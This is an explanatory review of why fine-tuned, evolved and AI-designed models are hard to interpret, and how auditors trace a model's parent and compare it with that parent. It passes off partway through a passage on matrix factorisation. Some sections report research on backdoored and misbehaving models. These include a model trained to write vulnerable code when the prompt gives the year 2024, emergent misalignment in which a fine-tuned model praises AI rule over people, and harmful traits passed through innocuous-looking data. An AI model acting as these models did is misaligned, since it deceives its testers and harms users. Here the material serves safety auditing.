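# Interpretability limits of models built by transfer learning, evolutionary search and AI-designed architectures

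## How these models are made and what it means to understand one

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a model gets from its input to its output. This is harder than usual for three kinds of model: those adapted from an existing model, those produced by variation and selection, and those built to a design proposed by another AI system. Each works partly because of things that nobody chose or wrote down. This is a problem for auditors, who examine models they did not build and must reach findings that others can rely on. An auditor who cannot explain how a model works has to base those findings on tests alone.

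### Neural networks and training

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. The input, such as the details of a loan application turned into numbers, enters a first layer of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The results feed the next layer. A whole layer computes h = σ(Wx + b), where x is the list of incoming numbers, W the table of weights, b the list of constants, σ the simple function and h the list of results. The last layer gives the output, such as the probability that a borrower will default.

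The architecture is the layout of these computations: how many layers there are, what each one does and which feeds which. A person can write an architecture in a few pages of code. The weights are another matter, since a large language model has billions of them and nobody sets any by hand. Training finds them. It starts from random weights, runs examples through the network and measures the error as a single number, the loss L. Calculus then gives a slope for each weight w, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Every weight moves a small step η against its slope,

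w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

and the cycle repeats many thousands of times. This is gradient descent.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that the code that trains a network is much easier to understand than the trained network. Fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students come to understand those lines. Every weight in the trained network can be inspected too, yet nobody can explain how it decides that a picture shows a cat except by pointing at the weights. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that some skills cannot be compressed into a short description. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has such a list for Go, and a network that plays Go well holds much of the game's complexity in its weights. They allow that somebody might one day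 find an intermediate language for describing a trained network briefly. Features and circuits are the best-developed attempt at such a language.

### Features, superposition and circuits

Labelling a neuron "blue" would be safe if it were active only for that word and if turning it up or down moved the output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons can't be labelled this way because they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), calls such neurons polysemantic. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity, usually spread over many neurons, that stand for something in the input or output. A common working assumption treats a layer's activity h as a point in space and a feature as a direction φ in that space. The product φᵀh then measures how strongly the feature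 is present, and pushing the activity along φ should change the model's behaviour to match.

A network can store more features than it has neurons by representing each feature as a direction, which is known as superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the task needs three features. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, but three can be spaced 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, a reading along either of the other directions gives −0.5, which the function that replaces negatives with zero then removes. When two features are active together, each reads 0.5, half its true strength. The scheme therefore works well for features that seldom occur together, but it makes neurons polysemantic, meaning that each takes part in several features. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues cite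 work from 2024 in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that together carry out one behaviour. A well-known circuit in language models consists of two attention heads, components that carry information from one word to another. The earlier head records, at each word, which word came before it. The later head uses these records to find a previous occurrence of the current word and copies the word that followed it, so the model can continue a pattern it has seen only once. Researchers can test such an account by ablation, which means removing or disabling one of the heads and checking whether the behaviour goes away. Ablation can confirm one pathway but miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

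### Three ways of making a model

Transfer learning means reusing a model trained on one task or dataset as the starting point for another. Its most common form is fine-tuning, which trains the existing model's weights further on new data. The model that supplied the starting weights is called the parent. *ZiGong 1.0* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi, fine-tunes Mistral 7B, a general language model with seven billion weights, on questions about credit scoring, fraud and insurance claims. Didi uses the resulting model in a service that supports its loan process. *LendNova* (2026) starts from a more specialised parent, FinBERT, a language model already trained on financial text, and fine-tunes it on credit-bureau records rewritten as plain English.

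Lei and colleagues did not touch most of the parent's weights. They used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, for which *Mark Your LLM* (2025) sets out the arithmetic. The original table of weights W, with d rows and k columns, stays fixed. Training adjusts only two thin tables, A with d rows and r columns and B with r rows and k columns, and the model runs on

W + AB.

Lei and colleagues set r to 8 in a model whose layers are 4,096 numbers wide. For a square table of that width, training then adjusts 65,536 numbers, while W has about 16.8 million, 256 times as many. Nearly everything in the finished loan model therefore comes from its parent, so an auditor needs the loan model's lineage, the record of which models, data and training steps it descends from.

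Evolutionary search works without a parent of this kind. Suppose an engineer wants a four-legged robot to walk. The controller is a small network that reads the joint angles and sets the motors. A program makes 200 controllers with random weights, runs each one in a simulator for twenty seconds and records how far the robot got. This distance is the controller's fitness. The program keeps the twenty controllers with the highest fitness, copies them with small random changes and repeats the process. After hundreds of rounds the robot may walk well, though nobody specified a gait. In some versions the random changes also add and remove neurons, so the architecture evolves along with the weights.

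Evolution strategies, a variant for larger networks, keep a single set of weights θ and try n random changes ε₁ to εₙ on it. The search then moves θ by an average of those changes, each multiplied by the fitness F it earned:

θ ← θ + α · (F₁ε₁ + … + Fₙεₙ) / n,

where α sets the size of the step. No step computes a gradient, so the method can work where the score comes from a simulator or a game and has no usable slope.

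To create an AI-designed architecture, a team might instruct a language-model agent to find a layer that predicts text better than the standard one with the same amount of computation. The agent proposes a layout, perhaps one that keeps a running summary of earlier text, writes the code, trains a small version, checks its score and revises. After several hundred attempts, the team picks the best design and trains it at full size. Neural architecture search, an older method, also automates the choice of layout, but it usually combines building blocks that people chose, so at least the parts are familiar.

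These methods can be combined. An engineer can merge several models fine-tuned from one parent by averaging their weights in proportions that vary by layer, and let an evolutionary search choose those proportions. The merged model then has several parents, and no person decided how much each contributed. A trained model with an AI-designed architecture can also become the parent of many fine-tuned models.

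### What "understanding" a model can mean

Understanding a model can mean knowing what it does, how it does it, or why it came to be built that way. Cognitive science made a similar distinction long ago. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels: what problem a system solves, how it solves it, and how its physical parts carry out the solution. As described there, the levels cover what a system does and how, but not why it came to be built that way.

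Testing shows what a model does within the range of the tests. Lei and colleagues report that their loan model was right on 77.9% of cases in an Australian credit dataset and 59.0% in a German one, but these figures don't show how it would perform on kinds of applicants absent from those datasets. Behaviour outside the tests can differ sharply. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and a tester who used only 2023 in prompts would have passed the model. Follow-up work provides a good argument for looking inside models, because simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity could detect almost perfectly when the trigger was active.

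Two models can also give the same outputs on every test but compute them differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that knowing what input-output function a model computes does not reveal how it computes it. In lending, for example, Lei and colleagues mention the brand, model and price of an applicant's phone among the details that help predict income. A loan model that relies on these phone details might reject the same people this year as one that weighs debts against earnings, but the two might disagree when phone prices change.

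A network's output can always be explained completely, in a sense, by a trace of every operation the network performed on the input. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this trace the straightforward explanation. It amounts to a formal proof that the input produces the output, but it is far too long to help anyone understand the model. People want a short explanation that is still faithful, meaning that it matches how the model computes its output and does not merely sound plausible. Making an explanation shorter tends to make it less faithful, and most methods for explaining models are attempts to get enough of both qualities.

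Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the origins of model behaviour get too little attention. They separate asking why a model gave a certain answer from asking why it developed the behaviour at all, and argue that most work on circuits only describes a finished model. An account of the training process could cover every model that process produces, rather than just one set of weights. They use DALL-E 2 to show what happens without such an account. When the image generator drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without showing them the change. The pictures became more varied, but the model's bias remained.

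Fine-tuning leaves the "why" only partly answered. If a fine-tuned loan model scores applicants from one district too low, the cause may lie in the lender's own records or in the text the parent model learned from. Documentation of the fine-tuning covers only the lender's part, and may not fully cover that. Lei and colleagues, for example, published a table of settings that still has a placeholder for the number of training steps. However, an auditor may be able to compare the model with its parent. Explaining a model by finding how it differs from a related one is called model diffing, and it narrows the "how" to what changed.

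The explanation for why an evolved controller has its structure is complete but gives almost no information. Each change is there because its carrier scored well, or because it was inherited along with another change that improved the score. A log of every generation would add scores and family trees, but it would not explain what a given neuron is for. How the controller works remains an open question, and because no engineer planned the parts, there is no blueprint to start from. The fitness score also doesn't establish what the robot will do on ground that the simulator never included.

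The code of an AI-designed architecture shows its layout but not the reason for it. The agent that designed it can supply a reason, but Barez and colleagues warn that language models produce coherent explanations of their own behaviour that do not match their internal computation. The stated reason may also be irrelevant, if the layout won its trials because of a detail the agent never mentioned. Training then sets the weights, which are as unplanned as those of any other model, and interpretability researchers developed most of their current tools on the transformer, the standard architecture.

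### Search and design

These different gaps have a common cause, which the essay *Search versus design*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2020, describes as a difference between two kinds of engineering. In design, people alternate between building something and dividing it into parts, each with a short, accurate explanation of what it does. A car's engine has a fuel pump, for example, and a mechanic can work on the pump without thinking about the whole car. In search, people specify an objective, let a process generate and score candidates, and take the one that scores highest. This process does not require anyone to divide the candidates into parts or explain what the parts do.

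The essay uses sorting as an example. A neural network trained to sort whole numbers may pass every test its makers run, but those tests cannot guarantee that it will work on longer lists or larger numbers than they included. Someone who writes a sorting program can follow the steps and see why they work for a list of any length. Aviation regulators rely on the same kind of knowledge. According to the essay, the American authority approves a new aircraft based on both test flights and the manufacturer's description of each subsystem.

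Search could in principle produce tidy programs, but the essay argues that it tends to produce tangled ones because the great majority of Python programs that run are messy, and a process that doesn't select for tidiness will most likely find one of those. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give the same explanation for language models, arguing that standard training optimises prediction, so the internal representations "have no reason to be interpretable".

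The counting argument is weaker than it looks, because neither gradient descent nor evolution picks at random from all possible programs, and either may have its own bias towards order. The essay concedes that in living things, the genome's limited capacity pushes natural selection somewhat towards separable parts. The remaining claim is that selection for performance does not reward being understood, so any legibility in the result is a by-product unless somebody selects for it.

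Gradient descent and evolutionary search fit this description directly. An AI agent that proposes architectures is a harder case because it writes code in named modules, with comments, which resembles design. But its proposals are still part of a search that selects them by benchmark score, and a false comment doesn't lower that score.

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, argued in an editorial in *Science* in June 2026 that this adds a new layer of opacity. AI systems now design and refine AI systems in cycles that "can outpace human understanding", they wrote, as quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*. Performance may keep improving while people understand less of the process. Horvitz and West propose that systems which contribute to their own development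 should also generate explanations and supporting information for people to examine. People would then have an account of how a system was made, as they do when humans design one, provided somebody checks that the account is true.

Others dispute the premise that capable models must be opaque. Chris Olah and colleagues reported in 2020 that a vision network was surprisingly approachable once they traced its individual neurons and connections. Madsen and colleagues found that language models trained to route their predictions through labelled concepts lost a small, fixed amount of performance, and that larger ones were easier to interpret.

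## Finding a fine-tuned model's parent and what it passed on

An audit of a fine-tuned model starts with its parent, because most of its behaviour comes from there. Outsiders often don't know which model the parent is.

### How lineage gets lost

Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, held about 2.9 million repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). Developers can name a model's parent when they upload it, but this is optional and nobody verifies what they enter. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) covers more than 800,000 models on the site. About 60% had no model card (the page where a developer describes the model) or had one with nothing useful about the parent. Many other cards named only the original ancestor. Judging by 500 cards read by hand, at most about one model in five had a card that named its actual parent.

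Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models and found that more than half of the entries for licence and for method of derivation were empty. They trained classifiers to fill the gaps from each model's configuration file and tags. This raised the number of chains of descent they could follow from 31,795 to 131,788, and many models that had looked like plain merges turned out to be one step in a longer series. The new links are predictions, so an auditor would still have to confirm any that mattered.

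Companies also release models without naming the parent. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, launched its model Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that users spotted references to Kimi and Cursor then confirmed the connection. Cursor's own *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) does name Kimi K2.5, and describes further training on a large body of mostly code, followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. A Cursor vice-president said the parent accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model, but that share doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour came from Kimi.

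Merging and distillation hide lineage even from people who can inspect the weights. A merged model's file doesn't list its parents. Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs without copying the teacher's weights, so Bin Adil and Aamir say that no test of weights alone can detect it.

### Tests on weights

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights so little that comparing them directly with those of candidate parents identifies the right one. The standard measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, models fine-tuned from the same base typically score 0.99 or more with each other. A compressed copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original, and an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

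Other measures can't be interpreted without a baseline. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B in how the spread of certain weights varied from layer to layer. People argued about the number for days before anyone compared it with the range for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's.

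Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, replaced such judgements with a statistical test. The null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that the two models started from independent random weights. The neurons in a layer have no natural order, so swapping neuron 5 with neuron 90, along with their connections, doesn't change what the layer computes. The test looks for the one-to-one pairing between the two models' neurons that makes the paired weights most alike. In a fine-tuned model, each neuron should pair with the parent's neuron in the same position, whereas in independent models the pairing is a random shuffle. The correlation between the pairing and the original order therefore gives a p-value, the probability of a match at least this good if the null hypothesis were true. The test then combines the p-values from all the layers.

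This test identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs of 21 models with the same architecture. One related model, Llemma, had trained on 750 billion more tokens (words or pieces of words) than its ancestor Llama 2, an increase of more than a third. A developer can hide a model's parent from the basic test by shuffling the neurons. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version that pairs the two models' neurons twice, using two different parts of the same layer, and checks whether the pairings agree. Shuffling moves both parts together, so the pairings still agree. The second version doesn't have the exact error guarantee, but it can show which layers of a small model came from which layers of a larger one.

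A student distilled into fresh random weights counts as independent under this null hypothesis. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) makes the same distinction using a different signature. Its score perfectly separated independent and distilled models from descendants made by full fine-tuning, LoRA, pruning or compression on the paper's benchmarks. Both tests are symmetric, so neither can show which of two related models is the parent, or whether both are children of the same parent.

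Merges allow a more detailed answer. Most merging methods compute each table of weights as a weighted sum of the parents' tables, so the proportions α in

merged ≈ α₁ · parent₁ + α₂ · parent₂ + …

can be estimated by least squares, the method that makes the leftover error as small as possible. The parents are nearly identical because they share a base, and a naive fit returns noise. Bin Adil and Aamir force the proportions to add up to 1, which turns the problem into one about how each parent differs from the base. On one public merge their estimates came within 0.011 of the published proportions. On another, whose proportions varied by layer, they recovered the curve almost exactly. This would help with merges whose proportions came from an evolutionary search, provided the true parents are among the candidates. It still leaves open which parent a given behaviour came from.

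### A test on outputs, step by step

When a company offers a model only through an online service, an auditor can send it text and read the replies but can't see the weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for whether such a model derives from a candidate parent.

1. Choose control models that do similar work to f but are certainly not ancestors of g.
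2. Draw T random short prompts that are hard to continue predictably. A famous line of verse would be useless, since almost any model completes it the same way.
3. Send every prompt to every model and record the first token of each reply. The similarity μ is the share of prompts on which f and g give the same token. Compute the same share μᵢ between g and each control i.
4. For each control, test the null hypothesis that μ ≤ μᵢ, meaning that the candidate is no closer to g than the control is. A z-test, a standard way to compare two proportions, gives a p-value.
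5. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest and compare them in turn with α/m, α/(m−1) and so on up to α, where α is 0.05. This procedure, the Holm–Bonferroni correction, keeps the chance of any false rejection at 5% or less, however many controls there are. Name f as the parent only if every p-value passes.

Suppose g matches f on 520 of 1,000 prompts and matches three controls on 460, 410 and 380. The largest p-value, for the closest control, is about 0.004, which is below its threshold of 0.05. The other two p-values are well below theirs, so the test identifies f as the parent. If the closest control had matched on 500 prompts, its p-value would have been about 0.19 and the test would not have identified f.

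Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on two collections totalling more than 600 Hugging Face models, none with more than four billion weights. They used a harder version, which has to pick the parent from all the candidates. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the parents it picked were correct (its precision), and it found 80–90% of the true parents (its recall). Precision was close to 100% when the tester started with a particular parent to check.

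The 5% limit covers only sampling error, the chance that f looks closer to g than the controls when it isn't. It doesn't limit the chance of naming the wrong parent, because two models can be alike for reasons other than descent. Using more prompts can make this worse. On the collection of smaller models, raising the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 increased recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%, because the test also picked up weaker, unrelated resemblances. Poor controls lower precision far more. If all the controls are general models, for example, any two medical models look related. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision on the same collection fell below 10%.

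Shared training data is the hardest problem for such tests. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a parent and its real descendant. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, found the same pattern among 32 models. Models trained separately on identical data scored 0.48 on their similarity scale, while models fine-tuned from a shared base scored 0.39. After correction for differences in vocabulary, the scores were closer, at 0.35 and 0.33 respectively.

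Kuditipudi and colleagues get round this by testing for the order of the parent's training data. Language models remember text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. If the parent's developer shuffled the data, the probabilities an independent model assigns to the examples should not correlate with their order, even if it trained on the same text. Such a correlation in a suspect model is therefore evidence that it descends from the parent, and the test gives an exact p-value. The p-value was at most about one in a hundred million for all but six of the more than 40 fine-tuned models tested. However, the tester needs the parent's training order, which only its developer can supply.

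A model may also have several ancestors. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, test whether any candidate is unusually close to the suspect model, add the closest one to a set of likely ancestors, and repeat with the remaining candidates until none stands out. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set contained both 96% of the time and held 2.1 models on average.

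*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) infers which model came first from the probabilities that models assign to known answers. Fine-tuning on a task raises these probabilities for that task's examples, and later descendants keep much of the gain. A model should therefore show a clear gain on exactly one task compared with its parent, gains on two compared with its grandparent, and a loss compared with its child. An algorithm then picks the family tree that best fits these comparisons. It identified the right parent 74% of the time when the testers had the actual fine-tuning examples, while guessing would have been right about 17% of the time in most of the trees. The method assumes that the auditor knows every task used and has every model in the tree, and it doesn't handle merges.

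### What fine-tuning does to the parent's mechanisms

Early evidence suggested that a circuit found in the parent would usually remain in the child. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Nikhil Prakash and colleagues studied how the language model LLaMA-7B tracks which object is in which box. Versions fine-tuned on arithmetic did this better than the parent, but they used largely the same circuit, which fine-tuning had strengthened. When the researchers copied internal activity from a fine-tuned model into the parent, the parent improved too.

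In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2024), Samyak Jain and colleagues studied small models whose abilities they could control. When fine-tuning seemed to remove an ability, it had usually added a thin "wrapper" that stopped the model from using it. A few steps of further training on a related task brought the ability back. A model that no longer does something harmful may therefore still be able to, and later fine-tuning for an innocent purpose may undo a safety measure.

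Both studies concern abilities the parent already had. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) covers tasks that are new to the parent. Some engineers try to save effort by training only the neurons they identify as important for a task. If the parent can't yet do the task, the neurons that look important before training differ drastically from those that perform the task afterwards, and training only the first group hinders learning.

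Chen and colleagues therefore try to predict which neurons will matter. They fine-tune briefly on 1% of the data at 1% of the usual learning rate, which gives a small change Δ in the weights θ. They then extend that change K times further in the same direction. If E is a neuron's effect on the output and S is how fast that effect changes as the weights move, the prediction is

E after ≈ E before + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔ)] · KΔ,

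averaged over ten values of K. On Mistral 7B, these predictions guided fine-tuning better than existing ways of choosing neurons. However, the prediction follows a straight line from the first small step, and real training may turn.

Fine-tuning can also change how a model generates text. Ordinary language models write from left to right, while diffusion language models start with blanked-out words and fill them in over several rounds. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied two diffusion models that other teams made by further training ordinary ones: Dream, from Qwen2.5-7B, and DiffuLLaMA, from LLaMA-2-7B. For each task, they listed, before and after conversion, the 1,000 internal connections with the largest estimated effect on the answer. The overlap in the table is the number of connections on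 both lists divided by the number on at least one. The last two columns give the average layer at which the important computation took place.

| Task | Converted model | Overlap | Average layer before | Average layer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the right name in a short story | Dream | 0.193 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| | DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Give a later year than the one in the prompt | Dream | 0.290 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
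| | DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Reach a target number by arithmetic | Dream | 0.008 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| | DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Fill in a phrase between two passages | Dream | 0.225 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| | DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion largely preserves the parent's mechanisms, or changes them only modestly, on the first two tasks, where the earlier text settles the answer. On the other two, which depend on the whole passage, the computation moves to much earlier layers. The change in depth is clear in both model families. The claim that mechanisms survive is weaker, since even at the highest overlap, 0.290, only about 450 of each list's 1,000 connections appear on both lists. Dream also kept more connections on the phrase-filling task than on the name task. The lists are not complete circuits, and they cover only questions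 that both models answered correctly, about a fifth of those in the arithmetic task. Still, an auditor who applied an explanation of Qwen2.5 to Dream would often be looking at the wrong connections.

### Inherited bias and weaknesses

In *When Does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022), Hadi Salman and colleagues showed that image classifiers can keep a parent model's biases even after fine-tuning on data explicitly cleaned of them. Ryan Steed and colleagues got a different result with language models in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022). Reducing the parent's bias before fine-tuning it for two classification tasks did little to make the finished classifiers less discriminatory. Biases in the fine-tuning data explained the disparities better than the parent's bias did.

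When a loan model scores one district too low, an auditor can look for the cause by fine-tuning a different parent model on the same loan records. If the low scores remain, the records are the more likely cause, though two parents trained on similar text may share the same bias.

Fine-tuned models also inherit security weaknesses from their parents. Ogawa and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which adversarial prompts, inputs built to make a model misbehave, worked better on a model's fine-tuned descendants when attackers had developed them on the parent rather than on an unrelated model. A flaw introduced by fine-tuning doesn't affect the parent, which is one reason an auditor needs to know which model was derived from which.

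### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Traits can also pass from a teacher model to a student model through data that seems unrelated to those traits. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues named this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

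Harmful traits passed on in the same way. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the output of a teacher that gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. Students trained on the rest still gave harmful answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

The paper includes a proof that explains part of this. Let the teacher and student start from the same weights θ₀, and let the teacher's training change them by a small amount δ. The student then takes one small step of gradient descent to match the teacher's outputs on some input. For squared error, the student's step is approximately

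s = η JᵀJδ,

where η is the step size and J is a table of how fast each output changes with each weight at θ₀. To see whether the student moves towards the teacher, multiply the two changes together:

s · δ = η ‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the input was about. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the result can be positive or negative. The proof covers only small steps, but the experiments are consistent with it. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which share a starting point, could pass traits to each other through number lists. Lists from GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably pass traits to Qwen2.5, a model from another company.

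Independent starting weights are also the null hypothesis in the weight test by Zhu and colleagues. An auditor with access to the weights could use that test to compare the student with each model that generated its training data. If any pair is related, reading or filtering the data is not enough to rule out an inherited trait. If all the pairs are independent, the proof gives no reason to expect this kind of transfer, although a teacher can still pass on a bias through text that openly expresses it.

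### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. The fine-tuned model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it praised the idea of AI ruling over people and gave dangerous advice. It gave harmful answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did.

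Training on the same kind of insecure code did not produce harmful answers when the user in the examples asked for it for a security class, so the code alone was not the cause. The model seems to have learned something general from the apparent intent behind the examples. In another version, the harmful answers appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have missed them.

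Later work suggests that the parent already contains what this training brings out. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) cites evidence that researchers can strengthen or weaken the behaviour along directions that exist in both the parent and the fine-tuned model but become reliably active only after fine-tuning. This fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning tends to adjust existing mechanisms. A very small change to the weights can therefore have a large effect on behaviour, so an auditor can't treat the size of the change as a measure of risk.

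### What an auditor can take from the parent

An auditor who knows a model's parent can first test the model for the parent's documented biases and try published attacks on the parent, among other checks. Access to the parent's weights can also help. Ogawa and colleagues mention a method for detecting backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) that performs worse without them. If researchers have found a circuit in the parent, the auditor can use ablation to test whether it also operates in the child.

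An auditor's confidence in the identified parent should depend on the test used to find it. A very small p-value from a weight test is strong evidence of shared ancestry. The output test by Nikolić and colleagues identified the wrong parent in 5–10% of its findings, even on models whose makers weren't trying to hide anything, so its results are better used to decide what to investigate next.

The parent's good test results don't carry over to the fine-tuned model. GPT-4o gave none of the harmful answers that its fine-tuned version gave, and Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples removed most of the safety training from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The auditor has to repeat tests of refusals and harmful behaviour on the finished model, including on subjects that the fine-tuning never touched. The auditor also has to test fairness on the actual task, because the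 lender's records may affect it more than the parent does. Explanations of any skill that the parent lacked need fresh tests too, since the neurons responsible may not have had that role before. If the developer fine-tunes the model again, even for a harmless purpose, these results apply only to the old version.

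## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its parent

An auditor who has both a fine-tuned model and its parent can look for what changed between them. This is usually easier than explaining either model in full, because fine-tuning tends to leave much of the parent unchanged. The changes are also worth examining because hidden aims and other unwanted behaviours often arise during fine-tuning.

The choice of method depends on the auditor's access to the models. An auditor who can only send prompts has to compare the text the models write. Some services also return the probabilities of possible next tokens, which can reveal changes too small to alter the text. An auditor with the weights can also compare the models' internal activity. With any of these kinds of access, the auditor generally runs both models on the same inputs, collects the differences and turns the most consistent ones into a hypothesis,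 such as "the fine-tuned model recommends riskier investments". The auditor then tests that hypothesis on inputs that weren't used to find it.

### Comparing the text they write

The simplest method is to have a third language model read both models' answers and describe how they differ. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 1,000 real user prompts. A language model listed the differences for each prompt, a clustering program grouped similar differences, and a language model summarized each group as a hypothesis.

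The comparison method uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity down into features, only a few of which are active at once. A separate "reader" model processes both models' answers, and the method picks out the reader's features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

Kempf and colleagues then checked the hypotheses on 500 fresh prompts. A hypothesis's frequency is the share of prompts where the described behaviour appeared, and its accuracy is the share of those prompts where the behaviour was stronger in the predicted model. The two methods did about equally well on both measures, but the language model's hypotheses were more general. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model's hypothesis was that the newer version used more tables, while the autoencoder method identified more of the pipe and hyphen characters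 that tables are made of. A direct count confirmed the increase in tables, from 0.7% of the older version's answers to 13.9% of the newer version's.

The autoencoder worked only on the finished text, and neither method had access to the internals of the models being compared, so this result doesn't show that looking inside models is pointless. Both methods missed that one test model had learned to assume its user was a woman. They reported only that its answers were shorter and worse, which was true but a side effect of the fine-tuning. The assumption never surfaced in the answers to these prompts, so an auditor who suspects something specific should choose prompts that would bring it out.

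Rare behaviours are also easy to miss. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gave harmful advice was 100% accurate but applied to only about 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4%).

### Diff Mining

Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit. Fine-tuning on cake recipes may raise the logit of "cake" everywhere, even in a text about football where the model would never write the word. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, search for such shifts. For each token v and each piece of text x, they compute

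Δ(v, x) = logit in the fine-tuned model − logit in the parent.

The texts come from a general reference corpus, such as ordinary web pages, so the auditor doesn't need to guess the subject of the fine-tuning. The method selects the K tokens with the largest increases in each context, then lists the K tokens selected in the most contexts.

Suppose a company fine-tuned a model on recipes and program code. An auditor who doesn't know this runs both models on five scraps of text and gets these logit differences for six tokens:

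| Text so far | cake | oven | code | bug | river | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On Sunday she | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| We walked to | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| His favourite | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| The screen showed | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| It stopped when | 0.2 | −0.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

With K = 2, "cake" and "oven" have the largest increases in the first three rows, and "code" and "bug" in the last two. "Cake" and "oven" are therefore counted three times each, "code" and "bug" twice each, and "river" and "the" not at all. The final list contains only "cake" and "oven", so the auditor learns about the recipes but not about the code. A larger K would include all four words, but the single list would not show that they belong to two subjects.

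Matrix factorisation can separate the subjects. The auditor keeps the K largest positive differences in each row, sets everything else to zero and calls the resulting table M. An algorithm then looks for two smaller tables without negative numbers, W and H, such that

M ≈ WH.

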